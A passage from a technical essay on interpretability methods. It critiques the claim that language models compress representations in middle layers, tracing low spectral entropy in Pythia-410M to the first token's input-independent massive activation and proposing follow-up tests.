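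The fourth-power bound gives a quick test that needs only the two published participation ratios. If one layer's ratio is twice the other's and both layers can be rescaled, their order is guaranteed only when the scaling factors within each layer differ by less than about 9 percent, since $1.09^8$ is about 2. This is a worst case, so the order may still be correct when the test fails, but the raw values alone don't establish it.

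### Testing the claim that middle layers compress

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues claim that language models compress their representations in the middle layers. This claim is a good test for these requirements. They measured the entropy of the spectrum at each layer, one prompt at a time, and found that it was much lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones.

Measuring in the residual stream raises no serious problem, provided one subtracts each vector's own mean in LayerNorm models such as Pythia. The width is constant across layers, and every layer of a model processes the same prompts, so sample size can't explain the valley. Sample size does affect comparisons between models, because a prompt of 100 tokens allows at most 100 dimensions, whatever the width, and different models can split the same prompt into different numbers of tokens.

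The choice of tokens changes the conclusion, because the first token's massive activation accounts for nearly all of the low values. In these models, each token takes information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's vector can't depend on the rest of the prompt. If the software always adds the same start token, that vector is identical for every prompt. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the massive activation as independent of the input, and in Pythia-410M it always appears at layer 5.

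In the middle layers, the most dominant direction is almost exactly that of the first token's vector, which can't contain context from the words that follow it. This conflicts with part of their interpretation, where they suggest that a few dominant directions in these layers preserve high-level context while redundant information disappears.

Removing the first token and recomputing the entropy at every layer would test whether the other tokens are compressed. Centering would then matter more, because a direction shared by all the remaining tokens could produce low entropy by itself. The next step would be to repeat the measurement on the normalized vectors that each block receives, with the gains applied. A valley that remained after these steps would be evidence that the model compresses the text.
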